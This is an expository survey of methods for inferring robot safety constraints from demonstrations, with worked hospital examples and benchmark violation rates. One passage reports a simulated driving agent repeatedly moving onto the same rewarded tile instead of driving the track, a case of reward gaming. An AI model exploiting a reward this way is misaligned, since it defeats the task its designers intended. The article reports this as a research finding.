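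Whether the expert gave up reward depends on what the reward is, so most methods assume that the learner knows it. Suppose a nurse always takes a long corridor to the X-ray department instead of a short cut through a courtyard. If only time counts, a ban on the courtyard would explain the detour. But a learner that doesn't know the reward can't tell whether the courtyard is banned or the nurse just dislikes the cold, in which case the corridor may be the best route even without a ban. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a known reward in the definition of the problem, although some methods relax this assumption.

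The assumption is often reasonable. Anwar and colleagues point out that a simple reward for the main task is usually easy to write, and that listing everything to avoid along the way is the difficult part. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, suggest either using a generic goal, such as minimising time, or learning the reward from demonstrations recorded before the constraint existed.

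### Ruling out cheaper routes

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) applies this reasoning almost literally, but uses costs instead of rewards, so the best route is the one with the lowest cost.

1. Take a safe demonstration and calculate its cost, such as its length.
2. Generate many cheaper ways of doing the same task. Each must start and end in the same places as the demonstration and respect everything already known about how the robot can move.
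3. Treat each cheaper alternative as unsafe. If it were allowed, a demonstrator who always takes the cheapest allowed route would have taken it.
4. Divide the space into cells and label each cell forbidden or permitted, so that the labels fit both the demonstrations and the alternatives.

For step 2 they use *hit-and-run sampling*, which picks a random direction in the space of possible trajectories, moves a random distance without leaving the set of cheaper ones, and repeats. For step 4, let O(*z*) be 1 if cell *z* is forbidden and 0 if it is permitted. The labels must satisfy

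Σ O(*z*) = 0 over the cells on each demonstration,

Σ O(*z*) ≥ 1 over the cells on each cheaper alternative.

Finding values of 0 and 1 that satisfy conditions like these is a standard problem called an integer program.

If a demonstrator passes up a path that better meets their objective, at least one cell on that path must be forbidden, but this doesn't show which one. Suppose a nurse walks around part of an apparently empty lobby, and the straight line would cross cells 4, 5 and 6. If other demonstrations pass through cells 4 and 6, cell 5 must be the forbidden one. Chou and colleagues learn more by changing only a small part of a demonstration. If moving a single point gives a better path, the new point must be forbidden.

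Many labellings usually fit the demonstrations. The method finds the cells that are forbidden in every such labelling by marking one cell at a time as permitted and checking whether the solver can still find a labelling that fits. If the solver cannot, that cell is *guaranteed unsafe*.

Under the paper's assumptions, the list is guaranteed to contain only forbidden cells, but it can omit some. In the experiments, it was often much smaller than the true forbidden region. The guarantee therefore protects the robot from needless restrictions. A hospital would need the opposite guarantee, that every cell the robot may enter is safe, and the demonstrations provide that only for the cells they pass through.

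One test used a 5-by-5 grid with a U-shaped forbidden region. The grid's cells can be labelled safe or forbidden in more than 33 million ways. Four demonstrations alone reduced these to 256, and adding the alternative paths that scored better on the task's objective left three. The three labellings differed only in two cells, and each marked at least one of them forbidden. No further demonstration could narrow them down, because no better-scoring alternative in any task passes through just one of the two cells.

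Chou and colleagues also prove a general limit on what their method can learn. To show that one point is forbidden, the learner must know that every other point on the path is safe, so the forbidden point must be within one step of permitted ground. If the robot moves at most five centimetres per step, the method can confirm only the outermost five centimetres of a forbidden region. A complete shell of that thickness would keep the robot out, because its first step into the region would have to land in the shell. But the shell often has gaps. When cost is path length, for example, the method cannot confirm points along a long straight edge, because no shorter path touches the region at just one of them.

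The method can also infer a rule about a measured quantity instead of a place. From a single demonstration of a robot crossing hilly ground, it found the exact slope above which the robot would slip. Human demonstrators were harder to learn from because they don't always find the lowest-cost route. In a driving simulator, the researchers therefore treated an alternative route as certainly unsafe only if its cost was less than 90% of the cost of the person's route. Above 90%, they lowered the probability that the alternative was unsafe as its cost approached that of the person's route. This test had the largest error of all their experiments.

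### Removing the most probable alternatives

Chou and colleagues' method narrows down the possible constraints but does not say which of the remaining ones is most likely. Scobee and Sastry rank them with a softmax rule for whole episodes. If R(ξ) is the return of episode ξ, its probability is

P(ξ) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible episodes. If a set of things *F* is forbidden, every episode that uses something in *F* drops out of the sum, which becomes Z(*F*). The probability of *N* independent demonstrations is then

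exp(R(ξ₁)) × … × exp(R(ξ_*N*)) / Z(*F*)^*N*,

or zero if any demonstration uses something in *F*. The numerator doesn't depend on *F*, so the most likely *F* is the one that makes Z(*F*) as small as possible without excluding a demonstration. Each episode's share of the original sum is its probability. The rule is therefore to forbid whatever removes the most probability without excluding any demonstration.

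Suppose four routes lead to the X-ray department. With no constraints, a nurse who cared only about time would take route A with probability 0.60, B with 0.30, C with 0.099 and D with 0.001. The learner is given 20 trips, all by route C.

| Forbidden routes | Probability of C on one trip | Probability that all 20 trips use C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.099 | 8 × 10⁻²¹ |
| D | 0.0991 | 8 × 10⁻²¹ |
| A | 0.2475 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |
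| A and B | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| A, B and D | 1 | 1 |

Forbidding A and B makes the nurse's behaviour ten times as probable on each trip. Forbidding D as well barely raises the probability further, because the nurse would rarely have taken D even if it were allowed.

The last row has the highest likelihood because a learner that may forbid any combination of things always scores best by forbidding everything that nobody demonstrated. This would make the robot useless for new tasks. Scobee and Sastry therefore add one constraint at a time, starting with the one that removes the most probability. They stop when the next constraint no longer brings the predicted behaviour much closer to the demonstrations, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In this example, the divergence falls from 2.31 to 1.40 when the learner forbids A, and to 0.01 when it also forbids B. Forbidding D would reduce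 it by only another 0.01, which is below the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry chose for their tests, so the learner stops and D stays permitted.

More trips would not change this, because the divergence depends on the share of trips by each route, not the number of trips. But the evidence that D is forbidden does grow with more trips. Once A and B are forbidden, a nurse who was free to use D would take it on one trip in 100, so the chance of avoiding it 300 times in a row is only about 5%.

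Leaving D permitted is harmless as long as the robot has no reason to use it. But suppose D runs through a loading bay where vans reverse, and wheelchairs are in fact banned from it. Under this softmax rule, C is worth ln 99 (about 4.6) points more than D. If the hospital later gives the robot 7 points for collecting parcels from the loading bay on its way, D becomes 2.4 points better than C, and a robot that maximises reward will take D every time.

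Scobee and Sastry similarly tested their method on 100 demonstrations in a simulated 9-by-9 grid. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because the agents would almost never have moved that way even without the ban.

They also tested the method on sixteen volunteers, who walked across a room around an obstacle on the floor. The researchers divided the floor into cells one foot square. The reward came from earlier recordings of people crossing the same floor without the obstacle. The method detected the obstacle in the middle. It marked only some of the obstacle's cells as forbidden, but those made people unlikely to walk through the others. It also wrongly marked three cells outside the obstacle. A lower threshold would have found more of the obstacle, at the risk of more such mistakes.

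The method requires every demonstration to obey the constraint. If the nurse takes route A even once, every constraint set that contains A has a likelihood of zero, and the learner will never forbid A, however many times the nurse takes C. The formula is also exact only when actions have predictable outcomes, so it is not exact if a wheel sometimes slips.

### Learning the boundary with a neural network

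Checking cells or features one by one becomes impractical for a robot with dozens of joint angles and speeds. Anwar and colleagues replace the list of forbidden items with a neural network that takes a state and an action and produces a number ζ (zeta) between 0 and 1. A value near 1 means "permitted" and a value near 0 means "forbidden". Multiplying the values at every step gives a score for the episode, which is near 0 if any step is forbidden. Training alternates between two stages:

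1. Train a policy to earn as much reward as possible while avoiding what the network currently forbids.
2. Run the policy, then adjust the network to raise its scores on the demonstrations and lower them on the policy's own episodes.

The adjustment comes from the same likelihood that Scobee and Sastry use. If θ stands for the network's internal numbers, the direction of steepest improvement is

(average of ∇_θ log ζ over the demonstrations) − (average of ∇_θ log ζ over the policy's episodes).

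The two averages cancel when the policy behaves like the demonstrator, and learning then stops. Another term pushes all the scores towards 1, so that the network forbids as little as possible.

With four routes, the first policy would mostly take A. The network would mark A as forbidden, the next policy would switch to B, and the network would mark B as forbidden too. The policy would then take C almost every time and D hardly ever, so training would do little to make the network mark D as forbidden.

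The network's output never quite reaches 1, so a strict ban would rule out every policy. Anwar and colleagues instead cap the expected cost, computed from the network's scores, at a very small number. The policy therefore only has to satisfy an expected-cost constraint, even though the inferred constraint is hard.

In one test, an agent was supposed to drive around a track and earned 3 points whenever it moved onto a marked tile. An agent trained on this reward alone moved back and forth onto the same tile, while one that also learned constraints from demonstrations drove around the track. The method also matched the expert with two simulated walking robots, one of which had 113 numbers in its state. Both robots could move backwards more easily than forwards, and the constraint forbade going more than three units back.

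An adapted imitation method did equally well on those tasks, but the constraints it learned did not transfer. Constraints learned from a four-legged robot were applied to the same robot with two legs disabled, and to a simple point-shaped robot with a different reward. Only the constraints from the paper's own method let the new robots reach expert performance. The constraints from the imitation method and from a plain classifier prevented all violations, but they were so restrictive that the robots got less reward than robots trained without constraints.

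### Making up violations

In this training loop, the network learns that a behavior is forbidden by comparing the demonstrations with a policy that engages in it. Running such a policy is harmless in a simulator but not on a hospital ward. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) presents a method called Counterfactual KKT that uses computer-generated violations instead.

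KKT stands for the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which describe the best solution to a problem with constraints. Suppose a nurse tilts the patient to exactly ten degrees in every lift, although a steeper tilt would save time. A nurse who wants to save time must be stopping at ten degrees because of a limit there. Write the constraint as *c* ≤ 0, where *c* is the tilt minus ten degrees. Leaving out the terms for how the body moves, the conditions are

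∇r = λ∇*c*, λ ≥ 0 and λ*c* = 0.

In the left-hand equation, the effect of the constraint exactly balances the reward gradient ∇r. The multiplier λ measures how strong that effect is, and λ*c* = 0 means that the constraint has an effect only at its limit.

Counterfactual KKT combines these conditions with simulated alternatives:

1. Fit a model of how the robot moves, using only safe demonstrations.
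2. Take a stretch of 24 steps from a demonstration, change the actions at random and use the model to predict what would have happened. Repeat this 64 times for each stretch.
3. Estimate the reward from each alternative, including the reward still to come after the 24 steps. Keep those that beat the demonstrator's own actions.
4. Train a network for *c* that is at most zero on the demonstrations, comes close to satisfying the KKT conditions there, and averages above zero on each alternative that was kept.

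Zhang and colleagues prove that any alternative that earns more reward than the demonstrator must break the constraint at some step, because otherwise the demonstrator could have followed it. The proof requires an optimal demonstrator and perfect estimates of movement and future reward, none of which they expect in practice. They therefore checked the alternatives the method kept in five simulated robot tasks, and between 92% and 100% of these alternatives broke the true constraint.

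The table compares Counterfactual KKT with ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learns from fixed data. It gives the average number of steps per 1,000-step episode at which the final policy violated the true constraint.

| Robot and forbidden condition | ICSDICE | Counterfactual KKT |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged, moving too fast | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| Four-legged, joints turning too fast | 82.3 | 15.3 |
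| One-legged, foot bent too far | 110.6 | 17.6 |
| Half-cheetah, too far back | 83.0 | 54.3 |
| Two-legged, moving too fast | 170.1 | 74.3 |

Counterfactual KKT had fewer violations than ICSDICE in all five tasks. It earned more reward in two of them and less in the other three. It learned its constraints from about 50,000 safe steps, while ICSDICE also used 200,000 steps from policies that might break the rules. Both methods used those extra steps to train their final policies, after removing the steps that each had classified as forbidden. Even the lowest average in the table, 2.8 bad steps, could mean a violation in every episode.

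Both sources of information were necessary. A network that learned from the alternatives alone rejected every step in the benchmark data, including the safe ones. One that learned from the KKT conditions alone was too permissive in four of the five tasks.

When engineers already know the form of the constraint, the learner only has to find a number, which it can do from a single demonstration using the KKT conditions. Zhang and colleagues estimated a limit of −2.98 for the half-cheetah, whose true limit was −3. For one of the four-legged robots with the same true limit, they estimated −2.05, which would stop the robot almost a unit too early. ICSDICE's estimate for that robot was −3.99, which would let it go almost a unit too far.

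Counterfactual KKT finds a constraint only if breaking it increases the reward. This suits two of the five tasks particularly well, because they limit the forward speed that the reward encourages. But suppose a lift that pulls out a patient's drip line is no quicker than one that leaves it in place. The search for higher-reward alternatives is then not particularly likely to produce such a lift.

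### Probabilities instead of a single answer

Scobee and Sastry's method produces a single set of constraints, which permits D just as it permits C, although the nurse took C 20 times and never took D. A Bayesian method can instead report how probable each constraint is.

Suppose the learner starts by giving each of A, B and D an even chance of being forbidden. After 20 trips by C, it is practically certain that A and B are forbidden. For D, it compares the last two rows of the earlier table:

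P(D is forbidden) = 1 / (1 + 0.82) = 0.55.

The probability has hardly moved from 50%, so the robot can detect its uncertainty about D and either avoid the route or ask. About 293 trips by C would raise the probability to 95%. As with severity, the result depends on the prior. If the initial probability that D was forbidden had been 1%, it would now be 1.2%.

*Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) presents a method that learns from bad demonstrations as well as good ones. A person sorts the demonstrations into groups, such as good, bad and very bad, and says roughly how far apart the groups are. The learner knows the reward for the main task and has to find out which features carry an extra penalty and how large each penalty is. Papadimitriou and Brown also mention an earlier method that calculates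 a probability distribution over possible constraints and can use it to choose what to ask the demonstrator.

The method searches over constraints and penalties with a random walk like Brown and Niekum's. Each step tries either switching one constraint on or off or changing one penalty slightly. Unlike Anwar and colleagues' method, this one doesn't need to train a new policy at each step, because it only has to score existing demonstrations. Although the walk samples from a distribution, the algorithm reports only the most probable constraints and penalties.

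To score a proposal, the learner calculates how probable the person's ranking would be. If R₁ and R₂ are the average rewards per step of a better and a worse demonstration, that probability is

exp(βR₁ − *m*) / (exp(βR₁ − *m*) + exp(βR₂)),

where *m* is the margin between their groups. A larger margin means that the proposed penalties must separate the two demonstrations further. In one simulated task, the true penalties for entering two forbidden areas were 10 and 100, so the method had to learn that one was much worse than the other. Papadimitriou and Brown report that it inferred constraints of varying severity more accurately than earlier methods. However, the information about severity comes largely from the person who sets the margins, and someone also has to supply examples of very bad behaviour. For a patient's fall, those would have to come from a simulator or from records of past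 accidents.

### Rules about order

Some rules concern the order of events, such as "don't lift the patient until a nurse has tested the belt". A list of forbidden states can't express this rule unless the robot's state records whether the test has happened, because otherwise the state during the lift is the same either way. *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) learns such rules as formulas in *temporal logic*, which adds words like "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic.

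The method alternates between searching for a formula and training a policy. The search is a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of formulas and produces new ones by swapping parts between them or making small random changes. A formula scores well if it rejects many episodes from earlier policies, but it scores zero if it rejects even one demonstration. Longer formulas lose points. The learner then trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible under the best formula. During training, the policy receives a record of which parts of the formula it has already fulfilled. The learner then adds the new policy's episodes to those the next formula should reject.

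In one task, the robot had to stay away from red areas at all times and from blue areas until it reached a green one. From 20 demonstrations, the method learned a rule with the same three elements. The learned rule required the robot to stay at least 0.267 from blue areas, compared with 0.25 in the true rule.

To test the formulas themselves, Cho and colleagues generated 1,000 episodes that fully obeyed each of four learned rules, then counted how many broke the true rule.

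| Task | True rule | Episodes that broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Always avoid red, and avoid blue until reaching green | 1.3% |
| Navigation | Visit red, green and blue in that order | 18.5% |
| Wiping a surface | Press firmly between two marks and avoid contact elsewhere | 0% |
| Inserting a peg | Once the peg is tilted, keep it against the hole, and keep it against the gripper until it is fully in | 11.2% |

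These figures, unlike a count of violating steps, estimate a per-episode failure probability for a robot that follows the learned rule perfectly. Trained policies did worse because they did not always follow it. When the holes in the peg task were tilted at new angles, the policies broke the true rule in 63.3% of episodes, partly because the training method lets a policy trade some violations for reward. Many of these violations were slight, and a real robot arm inserted pegs into holes tilted by up to 90 degrees, although the demonstrations had covered only tilts of up to 10 degrees. The researchers had also given every method in the comparison the features that appear in the true rules, which made those rules easier to infer.

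## How safe are policies that follow inferred constraints?

Cho and colleagues could count violations of the true rules because they had written the rules themselves. A hospital can't do that for rules that exist only in its nurses' habits, so it needs another reason to trust a robot that follows inferred ones. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) offer a theoretical reason by presenting a method, CoCoRL, whose policies provably stay within the limits that the demonstrators obeyed. They also prove that inferring a reward can let a robot behave unsafely, however good the demonstrations are.

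### A limit that no reward can enforce

Suppose a nurse can wheel patients to the X-ray department along either of two corridors, and an unwritten rule forbids sending more than half of the wheelchair traffic down either one. A policy with no memory of earlier trips can comply only by choosing a corridor at random with equal odds, so the nurse does that. An inverse method then looks for a reward that makes this behaviour optimal. That reward must score the corridors equally, because otherwise it would be better to always take the higher-scoring one. But with equal scores, a robot that always takes the left-hand corridor is also optimal, even though it breaks the rule.

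The proof relies on the fact that an ordinary decision process always has an optimal policy that takes one fixed action in each state, whereas some constrained processes have no safe policy of that kind. The learner might happen to return the safe random policy, but that policy's expected reward is no higher than that of the best fixed-action policy.

Adding a shared penalty to each demonstrator's own reward doesn't help either. Suppose one nurse has no preference between the corridors and another finds the right-hand one a point better, but both follow the rule by choosing at random. The penalties for the two corridors must be equal to explain the first nurse's choices, but the right-hand penalty must be a point higher to explain the second's. No shared penalty can explain both, even if the learner knows exactly what each nurse wants.

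The proof applies to limits on averages. A policy with fixed actions can obey a hard constraint such as "never cross the courtyard", and Massiani and colleagues showed that a large enough penalty can sometimes enforce one. So the proof is a good reason to infer traffic limits as constraints, but it doesn't show that inferred rewards must fail for the rules a hospital cares about most.

### Staying among the demonstrators

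CoCoRL needs several safe demonstrators who want different things, such as drivers heading for different exits. It doesn't need to know what any of them wants. It assumes that each unknown cost is a weighted sum of known features. If *v* is the list of weights for one cost and μ(π) is the list of a policy's feature expectations, the policy's expected cost is *v* · μ(π), and the limit is

*v* · μ(π) ≤ *d*.

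Now let the robot's feature expectations be a weighted average of those of *k* demonstrators, with weights λ₁ to λ_*k* that are never negative and add up to one. Then

*v* · μ(robot) = λ₁(*v* · μ₁) + … + λ_*k*(*v* · μ_*k*) ≤ λ₁*d* + … + λ_*k* *d* = *d*.

The robot obeys the limit because every demonstrator does, so the learner does not need to know *v* or *d*. The set of all weighted averages of the demonstrations is called their *convex hull*. With three nurses and two features, it is a triangle with one nurse's demonstrations at each corner.

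For example, suppose the nurses' expected pressure and tilt are (1.2, 0.5), (0.8, 0.9) and (0.6, 0.4), and an unwritten rule keeps the sum of the two below 1.8. The nurses' sums are 1.7, 1.7 and 1.0. A robot in the middle of the triangle has an expected pressure of 0.87 and an expected tilt of 0.6, for a sum of 1.47.

Chou and colleagues' method guaranteed that whatever it forbade was really forbidden. CoCoRL instead guarantees that every policy it permits is safe, at least on average, which is the guarantee a hospital would prefer. Lindner and colleagues also prove that nobody can enlarge the hull without further assumptions, because for any policy outside it, some set of limits would make all the demonstrators safe and that policy unsafe.

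In practice the feature expectations have to come from recordings. Lindner and colleagues give a formula for how many are enough to keep every expected cost within ε of its limit with probability 1 − δ. Their proof leaves out a square when it applies a standard inequality, so the printed number can be too low. With the square restored, and costs between 0 and 1 at each step, the number of recordings of each demonstrator is

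*m* ≥ ln(*nk*/δ) / (2ε²(1 − γ)²),

where *n* is the number of limits. Four limits, 200 demonstrators, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1 give about 48,400 recordings each. The printed formula gives about 19,400 if there are four features. Even then, an excess of 0.1 could mean an extra violation at the start of one episode in ten. A stricter version of the method accepts only policies that would be in the hull wherever the true averages lie within their margins of error, but with few recordings there may be no such policy.

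The experiments support the theory. In 10-by-10 grids with limits on how often the agent could visit certain cells, CoCoRL's policies were safe across 100 random seeds. They stayed safe when the goals moved, and when the agent trained with a 20% chance of random moves and then ran without them. The inverse methods used for comparison, including one that was given each demonstrator's true reward, broke the limits.

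The other test used a simulated road junction and five random seeds. The learner saw cars turn left and right, and then had to drive straight on. In another version, the surrounding drivers were cautious during the demonstrations and aggressive afterwards. Every policy CoCoRL found inside the hull was truly safe, and with about 200 demonstrations its returns were high. When it found no policy, the car stopped before the junction and received no reward. Cars trained on inferred rewards usually avoided crashes but ignored speed limits and safe distances. An imitator that replayed the best demonstrated policy was safe among cautious drivers but unsafe among aggressive ones.

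However, "safe" in these experiments means that an expected cost is below its limit. At the junction, the limit was 5% of steps for collisions and 20% for speeding. A car that was in collision for one step of every 25-step trip would be within the collision limit, at 4% of steps, but its *p* would be 1.

The hull does limit *p* in one case, when every demonstrator's expected number of collisions is exactly zero. Every policy in the hull then has an expected number of zero too, and since the number of collisions can't be negative, the probability of a collision must also be zero. But recordings can't establish an exact zero. If 200 drivers each record one trip without a collision, the formula for tests without a failure gives an upper limit of about 1.5% on their average collision probability, at 95% confidence. The robot might also copy just one of those drivers, and at the same confidence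 level, one trip without a collision only limits that driver's collision probability to 95%.

### Violation rates in a benchmark

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured what a hospital would want to know, the share of episodes in which a learned policy breaks the true constraint. They trained agents that knew the constraint, discarded any episode that broke it, and gave the remaining episodes to four methods as demonstrations:

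- GACL trains a classifier to recognise demonstrated behaviour and lowers the reward for everything else.
- BC2L also uses a classifier, but turns its output into a separate cost with a limit.
- MECL is the neural-network method of Anwar and colleagues.
- VICRL learns a probability distribution over how permissible each action is, and the policy has to satisfy constraints drawn from that distribution.

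In five of the tasks, a simulated robot must not go beyond a certain point, which usually lies in the direction that earns more reward. The other two tasks use recorded traffic from German motorways and require the car to stay below 40 metres per second or keep 20 metres from other vehicles. The table gives the share of test episodes with a violation.

| Task | GACL | BC2L | MECL | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
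| Half-cheetah | 0% | 47% | 40% | 0% |
| Four-legged robot | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 58% | 73% | 39% |
| Two-legged walker | 0% | 0% | 19% | 7% |
| Swimmer | 42% | 84% | 88% | 59% |
| Motorway, speed | 14% | 33% | 31% | 24% |
| Motorway, distance | 19% | 33% | 41% | 31% |

No method is reliable across all seven tasks, and on four of them even the best method breaks the constraint in at least 14% of episodes. Some of the low violation rates come from policies that achieve little. GACL's walker earned 28 points without breaking the constraint, compared with 127 for MECL's. On the motorway, GACL had the fewest violations, but its cars left the road much more often than those of the other methods.

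The zeros are also limited evidence, because they come from only 100 test runs according to the main text, or 50 according to the appendix. With no violations, the 95% upper confidence bound on *p* is about 3% for 100 runs and about 6% for 50. Showing at the same confidence that *p* is within the hospital's limit of one in 100,000 would take 299,572 runs without a violation.

Liu and colleagues then made the demonstrations worse by adding random actions until 20%, 50% or 80% of the episodes contained a violation. The learned policies broke the constraint more often as that share rose. GACL and BC2L degraded most. MECL held up best, but its performance also fell sharply at 80%. Random noise in the robots' movements did less damage unless it was large. Moderate noise sometimes reduced violations, because it led MECL and BC2L to infer stricter constraints.

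Inferring a constraint also doesn't help prevent accidents that the constraint doesn't cover. All four methods had trouble preventing collisions on the motorway, especially when the constraint was about distance. Liu and colleagues tried requiring a gap of 60 metres, which follows from the common advice to stay two seconds behind the next car at the average speed of 30 metres per second. Even agents that were given this limit learned to leave the road to keep their distance.

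### Missed rules and broken rules

A robot that follows an inferred constraint can break the true one in two ways. It can enter an area that the learner wrongly marked as safe, or it can enter one that the learner correctly marked as forbidden. If the catastrophe is any breach of the true constraint, then

*p* ≤ P(entering a region wrongly marked safe) + P(breaking the inferred constraint).

Suppose the robot makes 1,000 trips to the X-ray department. The learner has correctly banned the courtyard but missed the ban on the loading bay. The robot goes through the loading bay on six trips and across the courtyard on three, and one of these trips includes both. Eight trips break a true rule, so the measured *p* is 0.008, and the inequality gives 0.006 + 0.003 = 0.009. If the robot also uses a wrongly banned corridor on five other trips, the limit rises to 0.014 although *p* is still 0.008. A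 learner that forbids too much therefore loosens the limit, as well as making the robot less useful.

The hospital can measure the risk from broken rules by running the robot and comparing its route with the inferred constraint. After 299,572 clean trips, it could put an upper bound of one in 100,000 on that risk. It can't use the same log to measure the risk from missed rules, because a trip through the loading bay counts as clean under the inferred constraint.

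A simulator can separate the two risks because its designers know which states are unsafe. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (2025) start with a controller that can do the task but ignores safety, and with demonstrations by an expert who departs from that controller only to avoid danger. Their method compares the controller with the demonstrations to infer which states are unsafe, then trains a neural network to act as a control barrier function, the kind of safety filter that slows a robot near the edge of a safe set. The filter chooses the action closest to the controller's that keeps the robot inside the set. For comparison, they trained the same kind of filter with the true safety labels.

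| Simulated task | Collision rate, inferred labels | Collision rate, true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Point robot avoiding a circle | 0% | 0% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Car avoiding a square | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Quadrotor avoiding the ground | 17.1% | 1.5% |

With the true labels, any remaining collisions come from imperfect enforcement. Using inferred labels raised the collision rate by about 1.5 percentage points for the car and 15.6 for the quadrotor, which is a rough measure of the risk that inference adds. The difference for the pendulum is small enough to be chance. Part of the quadrotor's increase came from a training shortcut, retraining the filter only at the end. When Yang and Sibai retrained it in every round, which took about a quarter longer, the rate with inferred labels fell to 9.3%. Two older methods that learn barrier functions from demonstrations crashed the quadrotor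 in 66% and 75% of episodes.

The paper doesn't give the number of test episodes behind these rates, so we can't derive an upper bound on *p* from the point robot's rate of zero. The results also depend heavily on the threshold score above which a state counts as unsafe. Yang and Sibai suggest choosing this threshold by performance on validation data, which presumably requires knowing which validation episodes ended in a collision.

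The risk from rules that the inferred constraint misses depends on where the task rewards the robot for going. In the earlier example of four routes, the robot hardly ever used the loading bay until the hospital rewarded it for collecting parcels there. A low violation rate on one task is therefore weak evidence that the rate will be low on the next.

More demonstrations can reveal a ban on the loading bay, but not a rule about something the features leave out, such as the drip line. CoCoRL's guarantee doesn't cover such rules either, because a cost that isn't a weighted sum of the features can be high even inside the hull. In the junction experiment, the researchers gave the learner exactly the four features that the true limits restricted: speeding, driving too close, colliding and leaving the road.

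Unsafe demonstrators also add to the risk from missed rules. If the hospital's limit is an average of 0.01 unsafe steps per lift and one nurse averages 0.02, that nurse may become a corner of the hull, and the robot may then copy the nurse exactly. A change in the environment can raise both risks. On a more slippery floor, the robot might slide into a banned area even though it steered correctly, or into a part of the ward that no demonstration covered.

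### Soft limits and unfamiliar states

Many methods, including CoCoRL, infer or enforce a *soft constraint*, a limit on the expected total cost. Liu and colleagues explain that a robot under such a constraint can make an undesirable movement and recover from it, as long as the discounted total cost stays low enough.

A stricter approach multiplies step scores like those of Anwar and colleagues and sets the episode's cost to one minus the product, so one clearly forbidden step brings the cost close to 1. But over a long episode, many scores slightly below 1 can also raise the cost substantially. If each of 500 steps scores 0.999, the product is 0.61 and the cost is 0.39, although no single step looks dangerous.

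In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) object that judging whole episodes this way makes robots too conservative and gives them no credit for returning to safety. Their method, SafeQIL, uses a classifier to estimate how closely each state resembles the demonstrations, rather than inferring a set of constraints. SafeQIL penalizes unfamiliar states and discourages the robot from predicting more future reward there than in the most similar demonstrated state, which gives a robot that strays an incentive to return.

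They tested SafeQIL on four simulated tasks, using 40 demonstrations per task from a person at a keyboard. The table gives the average safety cost per episode. The "imitation" column is for a method that rewards the robot only for resembling the demonstrator, and the last column is for a standard learner that ignores safety.

| Task | SafeQIL | VICRL | Imitation | No constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
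| Reach a goal among hazards | 34.2 | 63.0 | 44.8 | 49.2 |
| Circle within boundaries | 29.3 | 5.5 | 34.0 | 392.2 |
| Press buttons | 70.1 | 34.7 | 98.2 | 299.3 |
| Push an object | 57.2 | 55.8 | 88.0 | 245.4 |

SafeQIL had a lower cost than the unconstrained learner on every task, while VICRL had a higher cost than that learner on the first. On the circling task, all three methods in the table cut the unconstrained learner's cost by more than 90%. But the person's cost was zero on all four tasks, and none of the methods matched that. SafeQIL's caution also reduced its performance. Its rewards for pressing buttons and pushing objects were negative, compared with 14.1 and 7.5 for the person.

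These averages don't determine *p*, since VICRL's 5.5 could come from a small violation in every episode or from a few very bad episodes. Each average comes from 120 test episodes, 40 for each of three trained policies. Even if none of those episodes had a violation, that would only put an upper bound of about 2.5% on *p*.

Nearly all the methods generally got worse when Papadopoulos and Vouros increased the number of demonstrations from 40 to as many as 320 on two of the tasks. They suspect that the human demonstrator's habits drifted between recording sessions, so the demonstrations contained different actions in almost identical situations. A hospital that pools demonstrations from many nurses could have the same problem, although CoCoRL benefits from demonstrators with different aims.

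### How strict is strict enough?

*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* addresses missed rules more directly. The user chooses a confidence level, and the method searches for a constraint that is, with that confidence, at least as strict as the true one. It can also indicate when there are too few demonstrations to reach that level, so the user can collect more.

If "at least as strict" means that the inferred constraint forbids everything the true one forbids, there are no missed rules, and *p* can't exceed the chance that the robot breaks the inferred constraint, which the hospital can test. Suppose the hospital has 97.5% confidence that the constraint is strict enough, and then observes about 369,000 lifts in which the robot never breaks it. That gives 97.5% confidence that the robot breaks it in at most one lift in 100,000. Together, the two give at least 95% confidence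 that *p* is at most one in 100,000.

This is the most promising route from demonstrations to a failure rate, but it relies heavily on the initial 97.5%. That figure concerns whether the inferred rules are strict enough. If they aren't, the robot may break a true rule in every lift, and the 369,000 clean lifts would be no evidence against it. The figure also depends on the method's assumptions, including a known reward. A learner can always make its rules strict enough by forbidding everything that nobody demonstrated, even if that makes the robot useless.

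### Learning from labelled episodes

People can often tell whether an episode went acceptably even if they can't state the rule. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) uses such judgements instead of safe demonstrations. A person labels complete episodes, or the beginnings of episodes, as acceptable or not. The method assumes that a violation can't be undone, so if a lift was acceptable up to step 20 but not up to step 40, the violation happened between steps 21 and 40.

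A neural network then learns how much each step contributed. It gives every step a factor between 0 and 1, and the product of the factors is its estimate of the probability that the episode is still acceptable. For a four-step lift, the factors might be 0.99, 0.60, 1.00 and 0.95, which multiply to 0.56, with the second step lowering the estimate most. Training adjusts the factors to match the products to the labels as closely as possible. The network also estimates its own uncertainty, which helps choose which episodes people should label next.

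The policy then has to earn as much reward as it can while meeting the requirement

P(the episode is acceptable) ≥ 1 − δ.

If people reject exactly the episodes that contain the catastrophe, this is the chance constraint *p* ≤ δ. Low and colleagues tested the method on 12 simulated tasks without giving it the true cost or the limit that separated acceptable episodes from the rest. They report that it reliably learned policies that satisfied the constraint and was competitive with methods that were given some or all of this information.

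They set δ to 0.1, so the requirement allowed one unacceptable episode in ten. A much smaller δ would be hard to enforce, because the learner replaces the true probability with the average of the network's estimates. If those estimates are too optimistic by 0.001 on average, *p* can exceed its target by that much, which is 100 times the hospital's allowance.

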